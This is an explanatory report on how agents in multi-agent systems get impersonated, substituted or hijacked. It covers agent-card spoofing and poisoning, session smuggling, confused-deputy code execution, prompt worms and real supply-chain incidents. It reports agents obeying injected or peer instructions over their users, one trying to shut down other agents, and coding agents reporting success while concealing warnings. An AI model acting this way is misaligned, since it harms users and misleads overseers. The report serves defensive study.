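# Detecting when an agent in a multi-agent system has been swapped or hijacked

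## What does it mean for an agent to be swapped or hijacked?

An AI agent consists of a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a trading account, and the software that runs the model. Companies now let agents hand work to other agents, which often belong to different organisations. The sender needs to know which agent has the work, what that agent is running, and whether it is still doing the assigned task. An attacker can replace the agent, change what it runs, or redirect it to a different task while the exchange still looks normal from outside. Sometimes the agent's own operator makes such a change without telling anyone.

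Whether an agent has been swapped depends as much on its harness, the software around the model, as on the model itself. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, uses the working definition "An agent is a model plus a harness." According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what input the model receives, which tools it may call, where the agent keeps its state and when it has to stop. Replacing the search tool therefore makes a different agent, even if the model stays the same. So does rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model before any task.

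An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a task among other agents and combines their work. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* describes one from the AI company Anthropic, a lead agent that analyses the user's question, plans a strategy and launches several sub-agents to search in parallel. A company that runs every agent in such a system can inspect them all, but problems start when there are agents it can't inspect.

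### One request between two organisations

For example, an investor's orchestrator might be able to read the investor's portfolio and place trades but not follow the news, so it asks a research agent at another company for a market briefing. The research agent searches the web and writes a page, and the orchestrator bases its advice on it. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks built a very similar pair, a financial assistant and a remote research assistant, to demonstrate session smuggling, an attack in which the remote agent slips extra instructions into the exchange before it delivers the briefing.

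Their agents communicated over A2A (Agent2Agent), an open protocol that Google published in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol and that the text of version 1.0 was finalised in March 2026. In A2A terms, the investor's orchestrator is the *client* and the research agent is the *remote agent*. The remote agent publishes an *agent card*, a file with its name, skills, address and login requirements, which the client reads to decide whether and how to send it work. A *task* is one unit of work, with its own ID and a state such as working, completed or failed.

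Related tasks and messages can share a context ID, which marks them as one conversational *session*. In an example from A2A's *Life of a Task*, a client asks for a picture of a sailboat, then asks for a red version in a new task with the same context ID. The remote agent can keep the session's history, so the client needn't repeat the original request.

A2A treats the remote agent as opaque so that companies can cooperate without opening their systems to each other. The client gets a card, a task ID, a series of states and whatever the task produced but, as Ghumare explains, not the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan. This leaves the investor's orchestrator dependent on what the research agent's operator chose to write on the card. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that no third party vouches for the model or the conduct behind a card. A signature on the card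 shows that nobody altered it after signing, but Ghumare notes that whether to trust the signer with the work is a separate decision.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and tokens

Identity checks for agents mostly reuse the cryptography of the ordinary web.

A hash is a short digest that a standard function computes from a text or file of any length. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. A good hash function also makes it infeasible to construct a second input with the same digest. Someone who recorded the hash of an approved system prompt can later check whether the prompt has changed by comparing that hash with the hash of the prompt in use, without reading either text.

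In a public-key signature scheme, the owner of a pair of keys keeps the private key secret and shares the public one. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) uses these signatures to identify agents. Each agent signs its requests, and its identifier is the hash of its public key, so nobody can simply pick an identifier. A valid signature proves that the signer had the private key, but it proves nothing about the software that used the key.

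A public key alone also doesn't show whose it is. A certificate is a statement that ties a key to a name, signed by an authority the receiver already trusts. In Nguyen and Husain's scheme, every organisation runs its own authority, which certifies that an identifier belongs to one of the organisation's agents, in a stated role, until a stated date.

An access token is a credential that a login service issues to an agent, which then presents it with its requests. It is typically valid for a limited time and a limited range of actions. A2A clients usually send it in the web request's headers, outside the message. Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it, though some newer kinds also require a fresh signature made with the rightful holder's private key. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations instead ran their agents on shared API keys. These are secret strings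 that several agents use at once, so the key doesn't show which of those agents sent a request.

### Four ways for the briefing to go wrong

Suppose the investor's firm has approved the research agent. The firm has recorded the agent's public key and its configuration (model, tools and system prompt), and has seen enough briefings to know how the agent normally behaves.

**An impostor answers.** An attacker sets up an agent with a plausible card and nearly the same name as the research agent, and the orchestrator sends its request there. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists naming attacks like this among the main threats to how agents find each other, because an orchestrator that chooses by reading descriptions may rate the imitation as highly as the original, or higher. The impostor doesn't hold the research agent's private key, so a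 signature check exposes it if the orchestrator knows which key to expect. An attacker who has copied the key passes that check. The briefing may not reveal the swap either, since an impostor can deliver an excellent one and still keep whatever the orchestrator disclosed in its request.

**In substitution, the right agent answers, but its model, tool or prompt has been changed.** The operator may have moved to a cheaper model, or an intruder may have edited the system prompt so that the briefings favour one company's shares. Nguyen and Husain include all three kinds of change among their test attacks because they pass every identity check, since the agent's key and certificate stay the same. The orchestrator must either check the configuration through attestation (signed evidence of what a machine is running) or infer the change from what the agent writes and does. That inference can fail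 for a long time, because an edited prompt may have no visible effect until a briefing concerns the favoured company.

**The right agent, in the right configuration, follows an attacker's instructions.** While searching the web, the research agent opens a page where an attacker has planted instructions for it. In prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in data it reads. *Caging the Agents* (2026) explains that this works because instructions and data reach the model as tokens in a single context window, and nothing reliably separates them. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, attributes the problem to a reversed order of authority. Text from the outside environment should rank below the developer, the operator and the user as a source of instructions, but most agents implicitly give it high trust. The attacker doesn't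 need access to the agent. The threat model of *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) requires only that the attacker control some of the content that at least one agent in the system processes.

A hijacked agent keeps its credentials. Otsuka and colleagues stress that its token is still correctly signed and its model hash still matches while it carries out an adversary's instructions. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which deals with agents on supercomputers, therefore ranks a hijacked authorised agent as the most dangerous threat there, since it acts with all the privileges of a legitimate user. The agent's behaviour changes, but sometimes only slightly. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) considers an agent that drops the user's request entirely, one that departs from it in places, and one that completes it but also does something extra, in which case the investor still gets a good briefing.

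Whether an event counts as a substitution or a hijack depends on what the firm includes in the agent's configuration. *Caging the Agents* describes an incident in which an outsider persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" and store it in an online document that outsiders could edit, with a link in the agent's memory file. Someone later added malicious instructions to the document, and the agent tried to shut down other agents and send unauthorised emails. A firm that had recorded only the model, tools and system prompt would have found no change in configuration, but it would have found one if it had also recorded the memory and the text of every linked document.

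**The agent was malicious from the start.** An attacker builds a useful research agent, gets the investor's firm to approve it, and then exploits the approval. The agent's key and certificate are genuine, and its configuration still matches the one the firm recorded, because the hostile logic was already there. If the operator adds that logic only after approval, the configuration no longer matches and the case is a substitution. The attacker model in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) covers both an agent that is hostile when it joins and an honest one that an attacker compromises later. Laws and colleagues observe that proof of an agent's authority to act doesn't establish that the agent carries out its task faithfully.

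| What happened | Key | Configuration | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impostor answers | Differs, unless the attacker stole the real one | Usually differs, but the client may have no way to see it | May differ |
| The right agent has a changed model, tool or prompt | Same | Differs | May differ, perhaps only on some tasks |
| The right agent follows injected instructions | Same | Same | Differs, sometimes only by an extra action |
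| The agent was malicious from the start | Same | Same | May match everything seen at approval, yet still betray the task |

### Why no single check covers all four

A key check can expose the impostor, but it passes every other case in the table. A configuration check can expose a substitution, but it passes the hijacked agent because the model and prompt are still the approved ones. To catch the hijacked agent, the firm has to check its behaviour. Even a perfect comparison with past behaviour would miss an agent that was malicious all along, because the firm would be comparing the agent with its own earlier conduct. For that agent, the remaining option is to compare what it does with the task it accepted.

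Chu states this argument in general form as a proposition about an agent system divided into layers. If a check reads data from only one layer and an attack changes data only in another, the check receives the same distribution of inputs whether or not the attack takes place. It therefore can't do better against the attack than no check at all. This holds exactly for a signature check against a swapped model, because the swapped model's requests carry the same agent's valid signature.

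However, the word "only" limits the proposition to attacks that leave no traces outside the layer where they began. Real attacks do leave such traces. A different model may write differently, and a hijacked agent may call a tool that a market briefing doesn't need. The proposition therefore can't rule out tests that look for these traces, though experiments are needed to show how well those tests work.

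Behavioural tests also can't be as exact as a comparison of keys or hashes. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a mismatch with an expected text doesn't show that the agent has changed. But variable answers still follow a distribution, and another model's answers may follow a different one. Otsuka and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from this variability that behaviour can't serve as an identity signal. A test that uses the difference between distributions will sometimes miss a swap or flag an agent that hasn't changed.

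A test's false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases it flags, and its power is the share of real substitutions or hijacks it flags. Both are needed to judge a test, since one that flags every briefing has a power of 100%. Under Chu's conditions the two rates are equal, so a check that flags 5% of honest exchanges also flags 5% of the attacks it cannot distinguish from them, and its alarms carry no information about those attacks. Hash comparisons can also raise false alarms in practice. If the research agent's operator corrects a typo in the system prompt and forgets to register the new version, the hash changes and an honest agent fails the check.

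Because attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 briefings come from a hijacked agent, and that a monitor has a power of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 9 of the 10 hijacks and about 100 of the 9,990 honest briefings, so roughly eleven alarms in twelve are false. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, there would be about 10 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be real if power stayed at 90%. But a stricter threshold usually lowers power, so the monitor would miss more hijacks.

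## How do attackers impersonate or hijack agents through other agents?

An attacker trying to misuse the investor's orchestrator may start as a stranger with only a published agent card. A more trusted attacker may run a remote agent that the orchestrator already consults, or may feed text to an agent inside the firm whose reports the other agents rely on. Researchers have demonstrated attacks from all these positions, mostly on test systems they set up themselves.

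### Cards that imitate a trusted agent

An orchestrator looking for a new agent can show its model the candidates' cards and ask which agent suits the task. Anyone who can publish a card can therefore influence the choice. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes two ways for an attacker to publish one. The attacker can register a cheap domain and put a card there, or break into a legitimate company's site and replace its card, which also exploits clients' trust in that company.

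*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu et al., 2026) tested whether models can tell a genuine agent card from a copy. The researchers made ten copies of each genuine card, each with one small change, such as a letter in the name swapped for an identical-looking letter from another alphabet, a different web address, or a version number one step higher. A model then chose one card for a task. Averaged over five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Grok 4, the model chose a copy about 82% of the time.

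But a model that picked at random among one original and ten copies would choose a copy about 90% of the time. Li and colleagues also report that the attack's success rate rose from 76% with three copies to 87% with five and 95% with seven. Random choice would give 75%, 83% and 88%, so most of that rise comes from having more copies to pick from. The models showed little preference for the copies and mostly couldn't tell the cards apart. Some of the changes gave them no way to identify the original, since a card doesn't show whether version 1.0.0 or 1.0.1 is the original.

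Only one kind of copy had a different web address. Choosing any of the others would still have sent the task to the genuine agent, so the 82% overstates how many tasks an attacker would have received. A real impostor has to put its own address on the card, which leaves a trace in the client's records. To recognise the impostor, the client needs to know the genuine agent's address or signing key from a source other than the card.

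### Cards that win tasks with exaggerated skills

An attacker can also get tasks without imitating another agent. In LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, a consultant from the security company's SpiderLabs team connected a host agent to four dummy agents: one that repeated text, one for weather, one for currency conversion and a rogue. The consultant wrote on the rogue's card that it did everything well and that the reader should always choose it. The consultant then asked the host for the value of one pound in dollars.

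In its printed reasoning, the host model identified the currency converter as the most appropriate agent, but it chose the rogue for its supposed versatility and priority. A rogue in that position receives the user's data and can return a slightly wrong exchange rate that nobody questions. The consultant's scenario assumes an attacker who has already broken into one minor agent and rewrites its card to attract the tasks meant for all the others. The test used one question and one unnamed model, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often.

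Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, measured how much wording alone can change which agent a model chooses. They gave GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model 106 requests to book flights, along with two cards for otherwise identical ticketing agents. The models preferred a positive description to a negative one about 98% of the time. That comparison overstates the attack's effect, because no company describes its own agent negatively. When both descriptions had a similar tone, the models still chose the slightly more positive one 84% of the time. Repeating a description three times got it chosen 89.6% of the time. Tripling the length of the name had the opposite effect, and the models chose the shorter name 96.7% of the time. Both models are now old, but a filter that looks for hidden instructions would not catch this attack, because the cards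 contain none.

A2A does not require anyone to check what an agent's card claims. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) turned the text of A2A version 1.0 into a formal model of states and transitions, then searched it for attacks that a participant could carry out while obeying every rule and using every optional protection, including signed cards. Expert review rejected about a quarter of the candidate attacks, leaving eleven. In one, an agent advertises a skill it doesn't have, receives confidential data for the task, and returns an invented result, all without the protocol raising an error.

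A card can also mislead by omitting some of an agent's abilities. Li and colleagues placed one agent with undeclared abilities in each of three otherwise honest systems, for travel, healthcare and finance. They instructed it to return invented results under a banner labelling them as fabricated. The systems, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not detect the mismatch between the agent's card and its behaviour in any test. Their scores on ordinary tasks fell, in healthcare from 0.872 to 0.595, so measuring the quality of their work would have revealed the damage.

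### Cards that carry instructions

Some attacks work even if the attacker never receives a task. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, published in March 2026, demonstrates one against a host agent that books hotels. The host downloads its remote agents' cards in advance. When a user submits a name, travel dates and payment card details, the host's model receives the request along with the full text of every stored agent card and a list of tools it may use. The attacker had hidden instructions in the description on one agent card.

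The model followed them. It first sent the complete booking, including payment details, to an address the attacker controlled, then delegated the task to the hotel agent as usual. It used only tools it had permission to use. Network captures showed the extra transmission, but the later steps looked like a normal booking. Keysight, which sells an attack simulator that includes this test, gives no success rate. The attack relied on a tool that could send data to any address, so restricting the host to approved addresses would have blocked this version.

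An attacker can hijack a delegating agent by putting hostile text in an agent card, which is an outside agent's description of itself. *One Agent to Rule Them All*, a conference talk, traces the weakness to the delegating agent adding the card's text to its own instructions. A valid signature on the card doesn't help if the signer wrote the hostile text.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched the public internet for manipulative cards. They probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards. Two human annotators labelled 282 of these benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card was for a cryptocurrency agent, and its marketing text included an instruction to readers to make that agent their top recommendation. The annotators judged only the text, so they would have labelled a hostile agent's card benign if its text looked innocent.

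The same team tested a defence in which a separate model, with no tools or memory, reads each card before the orchestrator does. On the 310 public cards, GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones (89.3%) and 5.0% of the benign ones. Because benign cards were so much more common, more than a third of its alarms were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 45.7% of the benign cards, too many for an orchestrator meant to work unattended.

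The researchers then inserted attacks into 60 benign cards. The best model reached a power of 97.0% and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. On a third set of 260 invented cards, power ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% across nine models. How well the defence works therefore depends on the model it uses, and an attacker can write for that model too. In one of the ten kinds of manipulation that the team catalogued, the attacker addresses the security checker and asks for a favourable verdict.

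### Session smuggling

Once an orchestrator accepts a remote agent controlled by an attacker, the attacker can use that agent to hold a conversation with the orchestrator. A2A allows a remote agent to pause a task and ask for more information, so extra turns between the request and the answer aren't suspicious in themselves. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, published an attack called session smuggling that exploits this. In its example, a financial assistant trusted a research assistant as a collaborator, and the user, who trusted the financial assistant, saw only its final answer.

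In the first test, the user asked to see an investment portfolio and then requested a briefing on AI market news, which the financial assistant delegated to the research assistant. Before delivering the briefing, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions. In answering them, the financial assistant disclosed its system instructions, its tools, the exact format for calling them, and the user's earlier conversation. The research assistant then supplied the news.

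The second test assumed the attacker already knew the financial assistant's tools, either from public information or from an attack like the first. This time the research assistant presented its extra instructions as processing requirements. The financial assistant bought 10 shares the user hadn't asked for, and the user still received a proper news summary.

Both attacks left a record in the financial assistant's activity log. In the first, the log had 17 rows of calls and responses between the original query and the final result. In the second, it had four unexpected actions, including the purchase. Unit 42 could watch these exchanges because it used a developer interface that displays every internal step, but a typical chat interface would show only the summary. The purchase would be easy to find in the log because a news briefing doesn't require trading, but the leak would be harder to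 find because each question could pass for a sensible request for context.

Unit 42 reports two successful demonstrations but no success rate, and it had not seen the attack in use at the time of the report. It doesn't regard the technique as a flaw in A2A itself, since any protocol that keeps a conversation's history would allow it. For sensitive actions such as trades, it recommends having a person approve them through a separate channel that the model can't influence and checking that the conversation stays close to the user's original request.

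The financial assistant's compliance fits a wider pattern. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested agents with access to a computer's command line, and every model ran an undisguised malicious command when another agent requested it. The agents had the same internal structure as in the study's tests of other attack routes, which points to trust between agents as the cause.

### Attacks through a shared session or a chain of agents

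A hostile client can also interfere with another client's conversation through an honest remote agent. Suppose the research agent serves many firms and keeps the investor's conversation under a context ID. Lotfi and colleagues found that A2A ties each task to the client that created it but has no such rule for contexts. Another client who logs in legitimately and knows the investor's context ID can therefore start a new task in that conversation.

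The research agent then answers the second client using what it learned from the investor. The second client's messages also stay in the history, where they can distort the investor's later briefings. The research agent's operator could find two clients under one context ID in its logs, but the investor's firm can't see those logs. The attacker has to learn a valid ID first, which should be difficult if the IDs are long and random.

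Attackers can also exploit longer chains of agents, because each agent knows only the identity of its immediate caller. Lotfi and colleagues describe a user who gives a task to agent A, which passes it to a hostile agent B, which passes it to agent C. If C needs a credential for an outside service, its request travels back through B and A, so it appears to the user to come from A. If the user approves the request, B can keep a copy of the credential as it travels down the chain.

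Lotfi and colleagues built machine-checked models of both attacks and of the false skill claims. In each model, the attack succeeded despite A2A's existing protections and failed once they added the missing rule, such as requiring each context to have an owner. This proves that the specification permits the attacks, but a particular product may already block them with its own protections. The team reported the context and credential problems to A2A's maintainers and is working with them on changes to the specification.

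### Hijacked orchestration

An attacker who controls no agent can still exploit the trust that agents in a system place in each other. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) assumes that all the agents are honest and the attacker controls only a file or web page that one of them will open. The attacker's goal is to run code on the user's machine, usually a short program that gives the attacker remote control of it.

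The researchers tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. AutoGen offers several ways to coordinate agents. Round-Robin calls them in a fixed order, Selector chooses the next agent at each step, and Magentic-One also keeps a ledger of the task's progress. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. To count successful attacks safely, they altered the code-running agent to write a marker to a file instead of running the attacker's program.

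The table gives the success rates for GPT-4o. Each comes from 60 runs, covering two wordings of the user's request and three versions of the attack.

| System | Malicious local file | Web page leading to a malicious file |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 97% | 58% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 95% | 65% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 87% | 73% |
| CrewAI | 68% | 62% |
| MetaGPT | 8% | 90% |

The same systems resisted simpler attacks. Three previously published styles of prompt injection succeeded in at most 1% of runs. When the researchers openly asked for the malicious code to be run, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it, while the Gemini models ran it in roughly 40% of cases.

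Triedman and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing the content that agents handle from the information they use to coordinate, such as status reports and error messages. They planted text that imitated an error message and gave advice that, if followed, would run the attacker's code. The file-reading agent only had to report what it had found. The orchestrator mistook this for a real error that the agent had encountered, and told the code-running agent to deal with it. In computer security, this is called a confused deputy, a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

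An orchestrator is useful because it can work around obstacles, but here it also worked around refusals. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent declined to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some, with a comment warning against running it. The code-running agent then ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning them. A system can therefore be unsafe even if the agent best placed to judge a request refuses it.

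All the messages came from genuine agents, so an identity check would have found nothing wrong. The logs did contain evidence, including the warnings. But when the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to sort the logs, it missed so many attacks that they went back to text searches and reading the logs themselves.

These rates are for models from 2024 and shouldn't be read as estimates for current ones. They also varied widely by model. With the same local file and Magentic-One, the attack succeeded against Gemini 1.5 Flash only 3% of the time. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in July 2025, reproduced the hijack in Google's Agent Development Kit, which shows that the weakness wasn't limited to the original frameworks. It gave no success rates, but it warns that more capable models can be easier to attack. The original results are mixed on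 this. Under Magentic-One, the attack succeeded far more often against GPT-4o than GPT-4o-mini with the local file (97% versus 35%), but less often with the web page (58% versus 88%).

Li and colleagues tested a related weakness on the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one attack, a hostile remote agent returned a document containing a script, and the host passed it on to the user. This succeeded in every test, and in 91% to 94% of tests after they added NeMo Guardrails, a commercial-grade filter from Nvidia. They counted the attack as successful if the script reached the client, so the results don't show how often it would have run in a user's browser. In another attack, a user got the host to forward a request for a remote agent's internal data. The filter cut this attack's success rate from 100% to between 23% and 48%, probably because internal addresses are easy to recognise.

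### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

A hijacked agent can pass the attacker's instructions on to its peers. Triedman and colleagues describe two early demonstrations. In Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024), instructions copied themselves between agents and led to harmful actions more than 80% of the time on GPT-4o. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a worm, Morris II, that spread through a simulated company's email assistants and extracted confidential data. Its success depended on the model and on how each assistant retrieved old messages.

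In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) studied how a malicious instruction spreads among seven agents running a simulated chemistry laboratory. The agents began a legitimate research project under an AI manager. After two messages, the researchers sent the malicious instruction to one of five agents, chosen at random. They excluded the manager, because of its authority, and the agent that controlled the laboratory robot, because it might obey the instruction directly. The attack succeeded if the instruction reached the robot's controller through the other agents and caused a simulated explosion.

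Without any defence, the laboratory stayed safe in 76.7% of runs across five OpenAI models, with 36 runs per model. GPT-4o-mini did worst, at 50%. The researchers recorded every message, so they could trace each chain back to the first agent affected. In a system spread across several companies, no single party would normally have all those messages.

Researchers test defences less often than attacks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, identified 44 works devoted mainly to evaluation. Of these, 42 tested an attack or failure, and only 16 of those 42 also tested a defence. Peigné and colleagues tested four defences. The most effective gave each agent a false memory of having received a malicious request, refused it and warned the others. This raised the share of safe runs to 90%, and to 86.1% for GPT-4o-mini. With general safety instructions, about 87% to 88% of runs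 were safe.

In a separate experiment with 5,400 trials, the researchers sent agents odd but harmless requests. For some models, the defences that made the laboratory safer also made agents more likely to refuse these requests, a drawback that a firm would miss if it measured only blocked attacks.

An infected agent doesn't always infect others, either. In a small group-chat test by Qiao and colleagues, one agent revealed a secret it had been told to protect, but the other two didn't repeat it. The test used an old, small model, and the secret came with no instruction to copy it, so the result is little guide to how text designed to spread would behave.

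An infection can also outlast the conversation where it began. In a Trail of Bits demonstration, a web-browsing agent read a hostile page and stored a planted instruction as a user preference. When the user later asked about a different page, the stored preference made the agent pass code from that page to another agent, which ran it. Someone investigating only the second request would see no sign of the page that started the attack. A security check on web content also failed when the instruction was in the link itself, because the check covered only the pages.

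More recent worms both persist and spread. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes one that moves between different agent frameworks, without human action, through files that the agents save and later reload. In *AgentWorm* (2026), a message causes an agent to write the attacker's instructions into its configuration file. The framework loads this file at the start of every session, so the model treats the instructions as authoritative. The agent then sends them to other agents as it works.

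At that point the hijack has changed a configuration file, and a firm that had recorded the file's hash could detect it. Messages between agents are harder to screen. In one version of *AgentWorm*, each infected agent rewrites the text before passing it on, which defeats a filter that looks for an exact match. The rewriting also garbles the instructions slightly at each step, so they can only spread so far.

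## Have agents been impersonated or taken over outside the laboratory?

Between August 2025 and February 2026, attackers stole the credentials of a deployed AI agent, hid a spying function in a tool that agents used, and published a tampered version of a coding agent. In other cases, researchers found that outsiders could have taken control of agents in working products, but nobody has found evidence that anyone did.

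### Stolen tokens from the Drift chat agent

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept records of their clients and sales. Attackers stole the access tokens that Drift held for these connections, along with the refresh tokens, which obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire.

Researchers at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant investigated the theft. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used the tokens from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data, which they then searched for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

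The tokens gave the attackers the same access as Drift's model, so they didn't need to influence the model. Salesforce received valid credentials for an application that each customer had approved. But some requests looked suspicious because they came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, or carried names of client programs that Google lists as malicious. The attackers deleted the jobs that had run their queries, but the logs survived.

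Larsen and colleagues published these signs so customers could search their own logs. They don't say who first noticed the theft or what revealed it. According to the security company Field Effect, Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August. The next day, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce, 12 days after the first known misuse.

On 28 August, Google reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens from Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to get into a very small number of Google Workspace email accounts. Google revoked those tokens too, almost three weeks after the attackers used them.

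### An email tool that copied every message

Agents often get their tools from packages that other people write. Many of these packages are servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside tools and data. One of them, postmark-mcp, let an agent send email through the Postmark delivery service. Its developer published it on npm, a public software registry. In version 1.0.16, he added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address he controlled.

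The security company Koi found that the package's publisher had copied Postmark's own code from a public repository and released it under the same name, so users could mistake the package for an official one. The package was a substitute for one of the agent's tools, and it continued to work. When an agent asked it to send an invoice, it correctly confirmed that the invoice had gone out but did not mention the second recipient.

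Koi's automated scanner flagged the change in the package's behaviour, and its researchers then found the line. Koi says the developer had earned users' trust over fifteen good versions, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. This package appears to have been legitimate for only two days. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* reports that the developer first published it on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version on 17 September. The public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dates from 26 September, nine days after that release.

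The number of victims is uncertain. Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using the package, assuming that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads at 1,643, which fits a package that was online for little more than a week. Neither figure shows how many agents sent real mail through it.

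When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. That stopped new installations, but copies already installed kept forwarding mail until their users removed them. A firm that had recorded the hash of an earlier version could have spotted the update, but one that first installed the tool after 17 September would have recorded the malicious version as the approved one.

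### A tampered release of the coding agent Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a second agent to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and the report's title became part of the sorting agent's prompt. The agent could also run commands, so an attacker might have been able to use a title to reach the credentials that Cline used to publish new versions.

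The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the weakness later that month and described it in *Clinejection*. In his tests on a copy of the project, the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, followed planted instructions every time. He reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company, without success. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the sorting agent the same day.

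By then, someone may already have taken the credentials. Khan had noticed failures in Cline's nightly release process between 31 January and 3 February that matched the traces of a known attack tool. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed him claiming to hold Cline credentials that still worked. He passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced them all, but it had deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active.

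On 17 February, an unknown attacker used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The package had the right name and came from Cline's publishing account, and its main program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version. The attacker had added only an instruction to install OpenClaw, a different AI agent, on the user's machine.

The security company StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) lists two signs that stood out before anyone considered what the added instruction did. Earlier releases had come from an automated build system, but this one came from a user account. It also lacked the usual provenance record, a signed statement that links a package to its source code and the system that built it.

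Despite the early alarm, Cline didn't withdraw the release and revoke the correct token until about eight hours after publication. By then, users had downloaded the package roughly 4,000 times. Cline later stated that "no malicious code was delivered", since OpenClaw is a legitimate program. But the users hadn't asked for it, and Likhith points out that it runs permanently in the background with broad access to the machine.

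Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) treats the hijack of the sorting agent as the cause of the false release. That is the most likely explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial. Khan presumes a connection but says it is unclear whether the earlier intruder came in through the sorting agent. If the intruder did, the attack moved from a hijack to stolen credentials and then to a substitution, and each step would have required a different check.

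### A hijack attempt that the agent reported

A few days later, an attacker tried to hijack another agent that worked on GitHub. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes a campaign against at least seven software projects between 21 February and 2 March 2026. The attacks came from a GitHub account presented as an autonomous AI agent. Most exploited ordinary build scripts, and several succeeded. In one, the attacker stole a token and took over the entire repository of Trivy, a widely used security scanner.

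The attack on a project called ambient-code targeted an AI code reviewer running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker proposed a change that replaced the project's instruction file, which the reviewer loads as trusted guidance. The new text told the reviewer to alter the project and post a false approval. The reviewer instead posted a warning that the file contained a prompt injection and recommended rejecting the change. The attacker tried again with instructions disguised as normal review guidelines, and the reviewer refused those too.

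Restrictions on the reviewer's tools would have blocked the changes to the project even if the model had obeyed. But the model could post comments, so only its refusal prevented the false approval. Two failed attempts against one model are too few to estimate a success rate. They also don't show that Sonnet 4.6 resists better than the Opus 4.5 agent in Khan's tests, because the two agents received different text in different places.

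### Flaws that researchers reported first

Companies use ServiceNow's software to run services such as IT support. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an outsider who knew an employee's email address could act as that employee in ServiceNow's chat system, without a password or a second login step. The system used a secret to recognise outside programs, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. Once a program supplied that secret, the system accepted the email address alone as proof of the user's identity.

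Costello considered this impersonation a fairly small risk by itself, because the replies went to an address that the attacker didn't control. The danger came from ServiceNow's AI agents, which could carry out a whole task without further messages. In his demonstration, an outsider posing as an administrator got a genuine ServiceNow agent to create a new administrator account. The vulnerable connection was there to let other companies' agents work with ServiceNow's.

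AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosted and supplied patches to customers who ran their own. It also removed the agent that Costello had used. The public vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence of attacks, and the GCVE database entry lists exploitation as "none". But an intruder would have acted under a real employee's identity, so past misuse could be hard to tell from ordinary work.

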